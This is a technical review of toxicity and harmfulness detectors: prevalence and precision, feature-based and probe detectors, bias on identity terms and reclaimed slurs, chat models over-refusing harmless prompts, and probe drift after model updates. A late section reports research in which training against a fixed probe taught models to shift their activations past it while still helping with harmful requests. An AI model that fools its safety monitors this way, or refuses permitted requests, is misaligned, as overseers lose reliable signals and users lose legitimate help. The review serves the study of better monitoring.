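Toxic text usually makes up a far larger share of benchmarks than of what a platform receives. Half of *Qwen-Scope*'s test set was toxic, compared with about 7% of the real chatbot prompts in ToxicChat, and the share on a well-behaved forum might be much lower. A detector that scores very well on a benchmark can therefore overwhelm moderators with false alarms.

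### The effect of prevalence

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts, 1,000 of them toxic, and runs a detector with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. On a benchmark with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, the detector's precision is 90% and its F1 is 0.90. On the platform, it flags 900 toxic posts and 9,900 harmless ones, so its precision falls to 8.3% and its F1 to 0.15. Moderators would read 12 flagged posts, on average, to find one toxic post. If the platform deleted flagged posts automatically, it would delete 11 harmless posts for every toxic one.

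The detector itself has not changed. Only the mix of texts has. If $\pi$ is the prevalence, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) uses this formula to explain why accuracy is misleading when one class is rare. The detector in the example classifies 90% of posts correctly, but a detector that flagged nothing would classify 99% correctly.

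Solving for $f$ gives the false positive rate that a platform needs to reach a chosen precision $P$:

$$f = \frac{\pi r (1-P)}{(1-\pi) P}$$

When 1% of content is toxic and a detector catches 90% of it, half of the detector's flags are correct if its false positive rate is 0.9%. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate has to be 0.1%.

Papers also use the term "false positive rate" for different things. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports a rate of 3.5% for a language model that judged GitHub threads. This is the share of flagged threads that were harmless (7 of 200), or one minus the precision. The model left another 4,800 threads unflagged, 4 of which were toxic. If the two groups are in their natural proportions, the model flagged 7 of 4,803 harmless threads, a false positive rate of about 0.15%. In three of the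 seven, the model mistook a discarded suggestion for toxicity, and in two, a user was impatient about an unfixed bug.

Other current language models raise many more false alarms. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI, GPT-5-mini caught 98% of the toxic posts in a human-labelled sample, but only half of the posts it flagged were toxic. The researchers instead chose GPT-5.4-mini, whose labels matched the human labels more closely.

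Developers can reduce false alarms by training on data with a realistic share of unsafe examples. *TWGuard* (2026), a guard model for Taiwan, was trained on data in which 7.2% of examples were unsafe. A version trained on balanced data had slightly higher recall, but a higher false positive rate and lower precision.

### Why any-feature rules add up errors

Some feature-based detectors, including *Qwen-Scope*'s, flag a text if any of their selected features fires. Suppose that each of $K$ features fires on a share $p$ of harmless texts, independently of the others. One feature stays off with probability $1-p$, and all of them stay off with probability $(1-p)^K$. The false positive rate of the rule is therefore

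$$f = 1-(1-p)^K$$

The table applies this to features that each fire on 2% of harmless texts.

| Features in the rule | False positive rate | Harmless posts flagged, of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1,980 |
| 2 | 4.0% | 3,920 |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9,512 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 18,110 |
| 32 | 47.6% | 47,136 |

To keep the total at 1% with ten independent features, each could fire on only about 0.1% of harmless texts.

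If a rule flags a text when any of ten features fires, its false positive rate depends on how much the features' false alarms overlap, and real features are rarely independent. When each feature fires on 2% of harmless texts, the rule's rate is 2% if all ten fire on the same texts and 20% if no two ever fire on the same one. In general, the rate is at least that of the worst single feature and at most the sum of all the rates. Ten features for similar swear words would probably be near the bottom of this range. Features for slurs, threats and sexual insults would be nearer the top, since different harmless texts set them off, but they would also catch more kinds of abuse than ten swearing features, which mostly catch the same posts. A builder cannot work out the rule's rate from the individual rates and has to run the whole rule on harmless texts.

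*Qwen-Scope* found that F1 changed little between one feature and ten. The extra features may have fired on the same texts as the first one, or they may have caught more abuse but also raised more false alarms, leaving F1 about the same. An F1 of 0.90 on the paper's half-toxic test set is consistent with a false positive rate of either 2% or 20%. If only 1% of texts were toxic, precision would be about 30% at the lower rate and 5% at the higher one.

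Longer texts also produce more false alarms, because these rules check every token. If a feature fires by accident on one token in 10,000, it will fire somewhere in about 0.2% of harmless posts of 20 tokens but almost 5% of those with 500. These figures are rough because tokens in the same text are not independent. People who write long posts would probably have more of their harmless posts flagged.

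If ten independent features each have a 2% false positive rate, requiring at least two to fire instead of one reduces the overall rate from 18.3% to 1.6%. The reduction is smaller if the features tend to fire together, and the rule would miss a short insult that activates only one feature.

### Toxicity Detection for Free

Hu, Piet and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) argued in *Toxicity Detection for Free* that recall at a false positive rate of around 0.1% is probably the most relevant measure in practice. Their detector uses a chatbot's own output scores to identify toxic prompts to chatbots, not toxic social media posts.

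Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers expected a model to be more likely to refuse a toxic prompt than a harmless one, even when it ends up answering. To test this, they had Meta's Llama 2 respond to 200 prompts 100 times each and counted the refusals. The share of refusals separated toxic from harmless prompts with 80.5% accuracy, but it caught no toxic prompts at a 1% false positive rate. The model apparently refused some harmless prompts all 100 times, so no threshold could exclude them and still catch any toxic prompts. Generating 100 responses to every prompt would also be far too slow.

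The researchers therefore looked only at the first token of the reply. Before choosing it, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and words that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry" and "Cannot", tend to score higher after a toxic prompt. Their detector, MULI, uses the scores of all the tokens. If $q_t$ is the probability that the reply starts with token $t$, MULI computes the log-odds

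$$z_t = \ln q_t - \ln(1-q_t)$$

and rescales each $z_t$ by its mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ on the training prompts. A logistic regression then adds up the evidence:

$$s = \sum_t w_t\,\frac{z_t-\mu_t}{\sigma_t} + b$$

An L1 penalty keeps most of the weights $w_t$ at or near zero. Like a linear probe, the detector adds almost no computation to running the chatbot.

Hu and colleagues trained MULI on half of ToxicChat and tested it on the other half, which has 4,721 harmless and 362 toxic prompts. The table shows the percentage of toxic prompts that each detector caught at four false positive rates.

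| Detector | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 98.34 | 81.22 | 42.54 | 24.03 |
| Score for "Cannot" alone | 70.72 | 33.98 | 8.29 | 5.52 |
| Llama Guard | 90.88 | 49.72 | 5.25 | 1.38 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 86.19 | 38.95 | 6.08 | 2.76 |

At a 10% false positive rate, Llama Guard's detection rate is only 7 percentage points below MULI's, but at 0.1% it catches about an eighth as many toxic prompts as MULI. At a 1.4% false positive rate, GPT-4o caught 71.8% of toxic prompts when asked to judge them directly, and MULI caught 86.7%.

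If 1% of 100,000 prompts were toxic, MULI, set to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, would flag about 425 toxic prompts and 99 harmless ones, a precision of 81%. Llama Guard's precision would be about 35% and the OpenAI endpoint's about 38%. But MULI would miss about 575 of the 1,000 toxic prompts.

The 42.54% figure is sensitive to the few harmless prompts with the highest scores, because on this test set a 0.1% false positive rate allows fewer than five false alarms and a 0.01% rate allows none. The top three were requests for something risqué, for flirtatious lines to send a partner, and for an invented tweet by an OnlyFans model. Annotators could easily have labelled these differently. Showing that a detector's false positive rate stays below 0.1% takes a much larger sample of harmless texts.

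MULI also had the advantage of training on ToxicChat's labels, while the other systems followed their own policies. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of chatbot conversations, MULI caught 66.85% of toxic prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate when trained on that collection, but only 31.31% when trained on ToxicChat. The OpenAI endpoint caught 63.74% at the same rate.

The method's accuracy depends on how well the underlying model has learned to refuse. On ToxicChat, recall at 0.1% was 9.39% with GPT-2, an older model without such training, and 18.23% with a compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The method may therefore work poorly on forums, since an insulting comment from one user to another doesn't ask the model for anything it could refuse.

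Each weight in MULI belongs to a readable token, but the weights are harder to interpret than they look. The weight for "Sorry" ranked in the top 3% in the detector trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, but much lower in the one trained on ToxicChat, in the range where weights are usually close to zero.

### Later results at low rates

Newer measurements at a 0.1% false positive rate are hard to find, and later work mostly uses 1%. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested language models as safety classifiers on chatbot prompts and responses. At a 1% false positive rate, a Llama 3 model fine-tuned for the task caught 40.0% of unsafe texts when it answered directly, but only 13.8% when it wrote out its reasoning first, even though its overall accuracy was higher with reasoning. If 1% of texts were unsafe, answering directly would give a precision of about 29%.

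In one study, reasoning made models more certain, including when they were wrong. One model's probability that a harmless prompt was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it wrote out its reasoning. Raising the threshold does not remove such mistakes, because the model is about as certain of them as of its correct flags. Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than using the probabilities of its output tokens. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, recall at a 1% false positive rate averaged 10.0% with stated confidence and 30.6% with token probabilities, both without written reasoning.

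These figures assume that the threshold produces the intended false positive rate, which may not hold on real traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several internal detectors to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On harmless ToxicChat prompts, a linear probe then flagged 12% to 20%, depending on the language model. On WildChat, another set of real chatbot prompts, it flagged 15% to 26%. Because the threshold was set on only 200 Dolly prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%, but not rates this high.

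The real prompts scored higher than the curated ones, which the researchers had also used as harmless examples to train the probe. Setting the threshold on other ToxicChat prompts instead lowered the false-alarm rate to between 3% and 5%. The detectors in this study were for jailbreaks, so their recall is little evidence of how well such detectors would catch abuse. But the calibration problem concerns harmless text, so a toxicity detector could have it too if its threshold is set on curated examples.

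### Harmless posts about harmful subjects

Detectors raise false alarms more often on some kinds of harmless posts than on others. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of four small chat models to find posts about self-harm. From X-Sensitive, a collection of English social media posts, they used 200 posts labelled as self-harm and 200 without any sensitive label. The best probe for each model had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.82. On a second set of 600 posts with cleaner labels, the range was 0.92 to 0.97.

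Most false alarms on X-Sensitive were mental health advocacy, posts that began with a content warning, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. These posts use many of the same words as posts by people in distress. The probes often missed self-harm posts that used metaphors, referred to pop culture or had a legal or news context. The researchers do not report how many errors of each kind there were. They used only the last token of each post, which can weaken a probe.

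Toxicity detectors can wrongly flag people who report abuse, argue against it or study it, because these people use the abuser's words. Suvarna and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated moderation failed to tell hate speech from people's recollections of hate crimes, which harmed the victims' mental health. A rule that flags a post when any one feature activates is particularly prone to this error, because one quoted slur can activate a slur feature and nothing else in the post can cancel the flag. A weighted sum could give a negative weight to a feature for quotation or condemnation, but an abuser could then lower a post's score by adding a line of condemnation.

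### Identity terms, dialect and reclaimed slurs

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) summarises earlier work which found that hate speech classifiers associate toxicity with the names of social groups, features of African American English, and reclaimed slurs. The classifiers rely too much on whether a word is present rather than how it is used. A classifier can learn to associate a group's name with toxicity if many of the training comments that mention the group are attacks on it.

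Researchers measure the effect of group names in two main ways. *When to Invoke* (2026) puts different group names into otherwise identical sentences and checks how much a language model's toxicity probability varies. AlgorithmWatch ran a small test of this kind on Perspective. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares how often 56 language models flagged 1,000 comments that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention White people. If one group attracts more abuse, a perfect detector would flag more of the comments about it, so a difference in flag rates does not by itself show bias. Comparing false positive rates on the harmless comments avoids this problem.

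Chance and Chang tested four moderation systems, four general language models and Perspective on 300 social media posts, each containing a slur against Black people, gay people or women. Members of the targeted community had judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed and the rest derogatory. WildGuard, a guard model built to judge requests to chatbots rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use. A platform that used it to remove posts would remove all of them.

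The other systems did only slightly better. Their agreement with the community's majority label, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, almost every system was at or below chance. Adding a sentence to the policy of ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, saying that reclaimed language is allowed raised its F1 for recognising reclaimed use from 0.45 to 0.64. The change lowered the scores of reclaimed posts by 0.13 on average, but it also lowered those of derogatory posts by 0.06. Much of the gain came from the model becoming more lenient, so it would also miss more abuse.

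The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems, because the annotators assumed that the author belonged to the group, while the systems had only the text. A short text containing a slur may not give even a good detector enough information to decide. A platform could also use what it knows about the author or the forum, though collecting data on users' ethnicity or sexuality would create serious privacy problems.

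### When the community disagrees

Even with that information, there may be no single right answer. The labels come from *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, in which 21 members of the three communities annotated posts. Agreement within each community was low, at 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Interviews suggested that some of the disagreement came from annotators' personal histories. The researchers recruited through professional networks for AI researchers, so the annotators do not represent their communities as a whole.

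The annotators also said whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author were an outsider. Except for the slur against women, Perspective's scores were closer to their answers for outsiders, so in effect it scored people using their own community's words as if they were outsiders.

Suvarna and colleagues tested moderation systems on posts labelled by members of the group that each post was about. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the eight groups.

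| System | Black | Latino | LGBTQ+ | Women | Average, eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 50.7 | 63.2 | 56.1 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 53.5 | 63.2 | 68.2 | 73.8 | 63.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 63.4 | 60.3 | 65.2 | 76.6 | 68.7 |

All three systems were most accurate on posts about women. The test set has 669 posts, or about 84 per group, so chance could account for some of the smaller gaps. Accuracy also combines false alarms with missed abuse, so the table does not show which was more common.

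The choice of annotators could still create false alarms, since a detector trained on outsiders' labels may copy their tendency to see more harm than members do. When the researchers fine-tuned the same Llama model on different labels and tested it against members' judgments, it reached 72.3% accuracy with outsiders' labels and 75.2% with members'. The difference is about 19 posts, so it is only weak evidence. A feature-based detector has the same problem, since its builder uses labelled texts to choose the features.

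### Group bias in internal detectors

No study appears to have measured whether feature-based detectors wrongly flag some social groups more than others. Evidence on other internal detectors is also missing, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test MULI across demographic groups. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), which presents moderation probes, warns that probes inherit the biases of the language model and the training data, and that error rates may differ between groups. It is reasonable to expect the same of detectors that use SAE features.

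The usual method of choosing features could easily introduce such a bias. Suppose a feature responds to the word "gay" and fires on 25% of the toxic texts and 1% of the harmless ones. The difference of 0.24 might put it among the top ten. Under an any-feature rule, the detector would then flag every post in which the feature fires, including a harmless post about someone's wedding. The overall false positive rate would rise by at most one percentage point, so a platform that monitors only the overall rate might not notice.

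A feature-based detector has an advantage here because a person who reads the list of selected features could spot the one for "gay" and remove it, if its label is accurate. A linear probe could learn the same association and spread it over thousands of unnamed weights. The builder could also test the detector on sentences that differ only in the group they mention and record which features change. The same test on a black-box classifier would show a difference in scores but not which part of the model caused it.

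## Tests with misleading wording and updated models

False alarms on quoted slurs and on harmless mentions of a group suggest that a detector may respond more to certain words than to a text's meaning. Such a detector could still be highly accurate on most datasets, because their toxic and harmless texts also use different words. Researchers have therefore built test sets with misleading wording. Others have checked whether a detector still works after its underlying language model changes. Nearly all of these tests use linear probes and requests to chatbots, so they provide less evidence about SAE features and abusive posts.

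### The text-only test

The text-only test trains a second classifier on the same labelled texts but gives it only the words, usually as word counts. If it does as well as the internal detector, vocabulary alone can predict the labels that well, and the detector's accuracy is no evidence that it uses anything more. The detector might still use more, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways. If the detector clearly outperforms the word-based classifier, it must be using something besides word counts, although that could be phrasing rather than meaning.

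Toxicity datasets often fail to separate wording from meaning. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a logistic regression on single words and word pairs reached an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak data, but a method based on activations beat it by 13 points on sentiment. The word-based classifier's AUC on toxicity rose from 0.836 with 500 labelled texts to 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe that beats word counts in a small experiment may therefore lose much of its lead when a platform has thousands of labels.

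A toxicity detector that relies on vocabulary is not necessarily a bad one, since a slur is real evidence of abuse.

### Probes that respond to phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied the text-only test and several harder ones to probes for malicious requests. They used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. For each request they took the last layer's activations at the last token and trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier, on them.

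When the training and test requests came from the same collections, the probes were more than 98% accurate. A classifier that counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

The researchers then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca collection and on one of two sets of harmful requests, and tested them on three other collections. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in Dolly as harmless. In HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests, they caught at most 31% and 43% respectively, and in the worst case none.

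Part of this collapse could come from the threshold. Wang and colleagues report accuracy, which depends on the threshold, so the harmful requests may still have scored higher than the harmless ones. The training data may also have contributed. One of the harmful sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions, so a probe could do well by telling questions from instructions. The Google DeepMind team corrected a similar flaw in its data, and its probe did well on unfamiliar requests.

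To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones, keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A detector that relied on either dangerous words or the meaning of the text would not have flagged these requests, but the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them.

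GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing. The table shows how often probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless data classified the texts correctly at each stage.

| Model | Source of requests | Original, harmful | Harmful words replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
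| Llama 3.1, 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The probes had mostly learned how harmful requests are phrased. Some of the altered texts are odd because the researchers told GPT-4o to prefer words that sound or look similar, such as changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". But odd wording alone would not explain why the probes so consistently misclassified these texts as harmful.

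Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent to probing. They got similar results with activations from the first, middle and last layers, with base models, and with two other kinds of classifier. However, they trained every version on the same kind of data, in which few harmless requests were phrased like the harmful ones. A training set with many such requests might give a different result.

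The researchers also asked three of the chat models directly whether requests were safe. The models were right 96.5% to 100% of the time on the original collections, which suggests they had knowledge the probes did not use. But the reported test did not include the altered requests, so it is unclear by how much the models would have beaten the probes on those.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench work

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tests whether chat models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless questions written by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "coke", and others use figures of speech, ask for definitions, or concern video games and historical events. The researchers made small edits to create 200 harmful counterparts, changing killing a Python process to killing a person, for example. Alarming words appear in both groups, so they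 are a poor guide to whether a question is harmful.

Two of the ten types are close to a moderator's work. One consists of questions about real discrimination against a nonsensical group, such as "Why should white grapes not have kids?", and the other covers nonsensical discrimination against a real group, such as gay people being unable to travel through time. The other eight test for requests for dangerous or private information, which have little to do with abuse.

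Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest questions. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026), most probes made a similar error and flagged requests for advice on Plague Inc., a game about spreading a virus. The strongest trigger words for the harm probes in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) included the ordinary words "say", "top" and "stopped".

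XSTest is small, and newer chat models answer nearly all of its harmless questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of such questions to produce 80,000 harmless prompts that chat models might refuse. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, first wrote 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, including hate and violence. It then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound harmful but be safe, such as a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play.

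Three other language models classified every rewritten prompt, and the researchers kept those that a majority labeled safe. If a prompt failed, a model without safety training answered it, and the three models reassessed the prompt based on that answer. The hard subset contains about 1,300 safe prompts that several leading chat models had refused, and the toxic subset contains about 650 of the rejected prompts.

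The labels in the hard subset may be less reliable than those in the full set. In a comparison with experts, the three judges together passed 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues estimate that if 10% of prompts were toxic before labelling, about 1.8% of those labelled safe would be toxic. In a set of 80,000, that is 1,440 prompts, more than the entire hard subset. These mislabelled prompts are probably concentrated in the hard subset, because chat models are more likely to refuse toxic prompts. Some of a detector's "false alarms" on the hard subset could therefore be correct flags.

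### Four model families on both tests

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest and compared them with text-only classifiers on both benchmarks. He used four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one Llama 3.1. The probe was a logistic regression on the average activations of a prompt's last eight tokens.

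Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each with harmless questions and their harmful counterparts. He trained the probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth, repeating this for every group. The training data therefore never included the type of question being tested, and the harmless and harmful questions in the test shared their alarming words. The best text-only classifier, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The probes' AUCs were 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

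He then tested the same method on 2,474 prompts from other datasets: 1,319 from OR-Bench's hard subset, 655 from its toxic subset and 500 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The OR-Bench AUC below compares only the toxic and hard prompts. The last three columns give the share of prompts that each probe flagged at its default threshold, a 50% estimated probability of harm.

| Detector | AUC, XSTest | AUC, OR-Bench | Toxic, flagged | Harmless but alarming, flagged | Ordinary, flagged |
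|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B probe | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B probe | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B probe | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B probe | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% | 0% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | | | |

On the new prompts, the probes' lead over the text-only classifier fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. For the Llama model, the lead was small enough to be due to chance. So the probes detect something beyond the words, but much of what they detect is whether a prompt sounds harmful.

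The probes' scores depend on which harmless texts are used in the test. Every probe had an AUC of at least 0.944 when the harmless texts were the ordinary instructions, but between 0.669 and 0.840 when they were the alarming but harmless prompts. A platform that tests on random harmless posts would see scores similar to those for the ordinary instructions, but posts that discuss, quote or joke about abuse are closer to the alarming prompts.

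*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested probes on 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests that shared topics and similar wording. When the scores of such requests overlap, lowering the blocking threshold catches more of the harmful ones but also blocks more of the harmless ones.

Tsatsos trained the probes and the text-only classifiers on only 450 questions, which probably made both less accurate. His results also rely on OR-Bench's labels, which contain the errors described above. Even if a fifth of the alarming prompts labelled harmless were really toxic and the probes had flagged all of those, the probes would still have flagged between 11% and 28% of the rest.

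### Using a probe on the next version of a model

Language models change often, and each new version produces different activations. Tsatsos tested whether a probe trained on a base model still works on two models derived from it. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a reasoning model that the company DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on text written by a stronger model (distillation).

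He found that each model's "safety direction", the line from its average activations on harmless XSTest prompts to its average on harmful ones, had rotated by 17° to 35°. The old probes, applied unchanged, still did about as well as before. Their AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

A probe can still work after the line between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts has turned. In a simplified example, each text has two activations and the probe uses only the first. In the base model, harmful prompts average 4 higher than harmless ones on the first activation and the same on the second. In the new model, they average 4 higher on the first and 2.8 higher on the second. The line between the two averages has turned by 35°, but the probe works as well as before because the gap in the first activation is still 4. In a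 real model, a probe's score also depends only on the activations along its weight vector, so changes at right angles to that vector have no effect.

Rotation does some damage if the gap between the two classes keeps its length and turns away from the probe. The gap that the probe measures then shrinks by a factor of $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle. If the scores in both classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart, the AUC is

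$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. On DeepSeek's version of the Llama model, a freshly trained probe had an AUC of 0.930, so $d$ is about 2.09. A rotation of 35° would cut this to about 1.71 and the AUC to 0.887. The old probe actually reached 0.897, against 0.908 on the base model. In all four families the old probe kept more of the separation than the angle predicts, though Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it rests on four values. The new models also separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better than the base models, which made up for some of the loss.

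Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found much larger losses. Duan trained probes for four purposes on two small chat models and tested them at six layers after 12 kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with small add-on weights, a common way to customise a model, lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all updates, AUC for harmfulness probes fell by that much in 36% of cases.

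The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Duan trained one of the four kinds of probe on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used. That kind was the most stable, with a large drop in only 8% of cases. The harmfulness probes used a broader collection of prompts. Results from XSTest alone may therefore make probes look more durable than they are.

Probes retrained on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the information they use usually survived the update. Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same texts through the old and new models and uses the pairs of activations to align the two. The method repaired all 111 failed cases that Duan tried it on, counting a case as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or if its AUC rose above 0.70.

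### Using an autoencoder on a chat model

Most published SAEs are trained on base models, so a builder using a chat model needs to know whether they still work there. In *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this on three pairs of models by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checking how well the model still predicted text.

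For Mistral 7B, an SAE trained on the base model did almost as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself, except on the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations. The result was similar for Qwen 1.5. The SAE for Gemma's first 2-billion-parameter model did not transfer to the chat version, probably because chat training had changed that model's weights more than usual. For Mistral, training an existing SAE on another 5 million tokens also worked, whereas training a new one took 800 million.

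A toxicity detector needs the same features to fire on the same texts after a model is updated, and good reconstruction does not guarantee this. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The reconstructions were only 7% to 8% worse than on the base models. But on the 13% to 17% of tokens where the base and chat models' activations differed most, only 10% to 50% of the features that fired on a token in either model fired in both.

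In a case study closer to detection, Galichin and colleagues ranked the SAE's features for Gemma 2 2B by how much more strongly they fired on harmful instructions than on harmless ones, once in the base model and once in the chat model. Only five features appeared in both top-64 lists, so most features chosen on the base model would have been the wrong ones for the chat model. This overlap may be unusually low because chat training teaches models to refuse harmful instructions. Features for insults could be more stable, but Galichin and colleagues did not test any.

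*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can also change features when the activations barely move. One reason could be that small differences can switch SAE features on or off. If an SAE keeps only the 100 strongest features at each token, a slight change can move a feature from 100th to 101st place and set its value to zero, while a linear probe's score would change only slightly. Such switching could greatly affect an any-feature rule like *Qwen-Scope*'s. The builder may be able to keep the SAE after an update, but should repeat the search for features on the new model.

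### Why the threshold has to be reset

A model update can change a detector's number of false alarms without changing its AUC. If the update raises every text's score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUC stay the same, but more harmless texts score above the old threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update raises all scores by 1.3, the same threshold flags 15%. On a platform with 99,000 harmless posts, false alarms would rise from 990 to about 15,000.

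In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 public model updates. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The AUC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18, so a platform that checked only the AUC would have missed these changes.

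Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the updated model and used the new scores to reset the threshold. This returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons in the first phase of their study, without any new labels. Duan's method of aligning the activations was not enough by itself. One version of it left the false positive rate well off target in every case Shire and Kim tried.

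New texts can require a new threshold even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest questions. On OR-Bench, the same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts, because those prompts scored lower.

### Training a model against its detector

People can also word inputs to mislead internal detectors. If a developer uses a detector's score to train the model, for example to make a chatbot less toxic, the model may learn to change its activations without changing its behaviour.

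*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tested training with a probe on two chat models that comply with harmful requests. At each step, the model wrote responses, the probe scored its activations, and training pushed the scores towards "harmless". A second training term limited how far the model drifted from its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

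When the probe stayed fixed during training, its penalty fell to zero, but the responses to 100 harmful prompts still had an average harmfulness score above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had moved the activations to the other side of the probe's boundary without stopping the model from helping with harmful requests.

When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, however, harmful compliance fell substantially, with little loss of general ability. The models still rarely refused outright. Some responses treated a harmful request as harmless, such as by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish". Others were garbled, especially those from one of the two models, so part of the drop in harmful compliance came from broken text.

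The researchers then trained new probes from scratch on the finished models. The new probes had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for probes on the original models. The test texts were held out from the dataset used to train the earlier probes, so the results show that the models still distinguished harmful from harmless text of that kind. The researchers leave open whether longer or stronger training would change the results. A company that trains its chatbot against a toxicity detector would at least have to replace the detector afterwards, because the old detector's scores would no longer be a good guide to the chatbot's behaviour.

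## Whether a feature's label says what it detects

In most comparisons, a linear probe is about as accurate as a feature-based detector, so the main reason to choose features is that people can interpret them. Suppose a detector flags a comment because a feature labelled "insults aimed at a person" fired on the fourth word. A moderator who accepts this explanation may be relying on any of three claims, each of which needs its own test.

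| Claim | Test | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature correlates with toxicity | Compare how often it fires on toxic and harmless texts | The detector's accuracy |
| The label is accurate | Use the label to predict which new texts the feature fires on | Whether people understand a flag |
| The language model uses the feature | Switch the feature off and see whether the model's output changes | Whether the feature explains the model's own behaviour |

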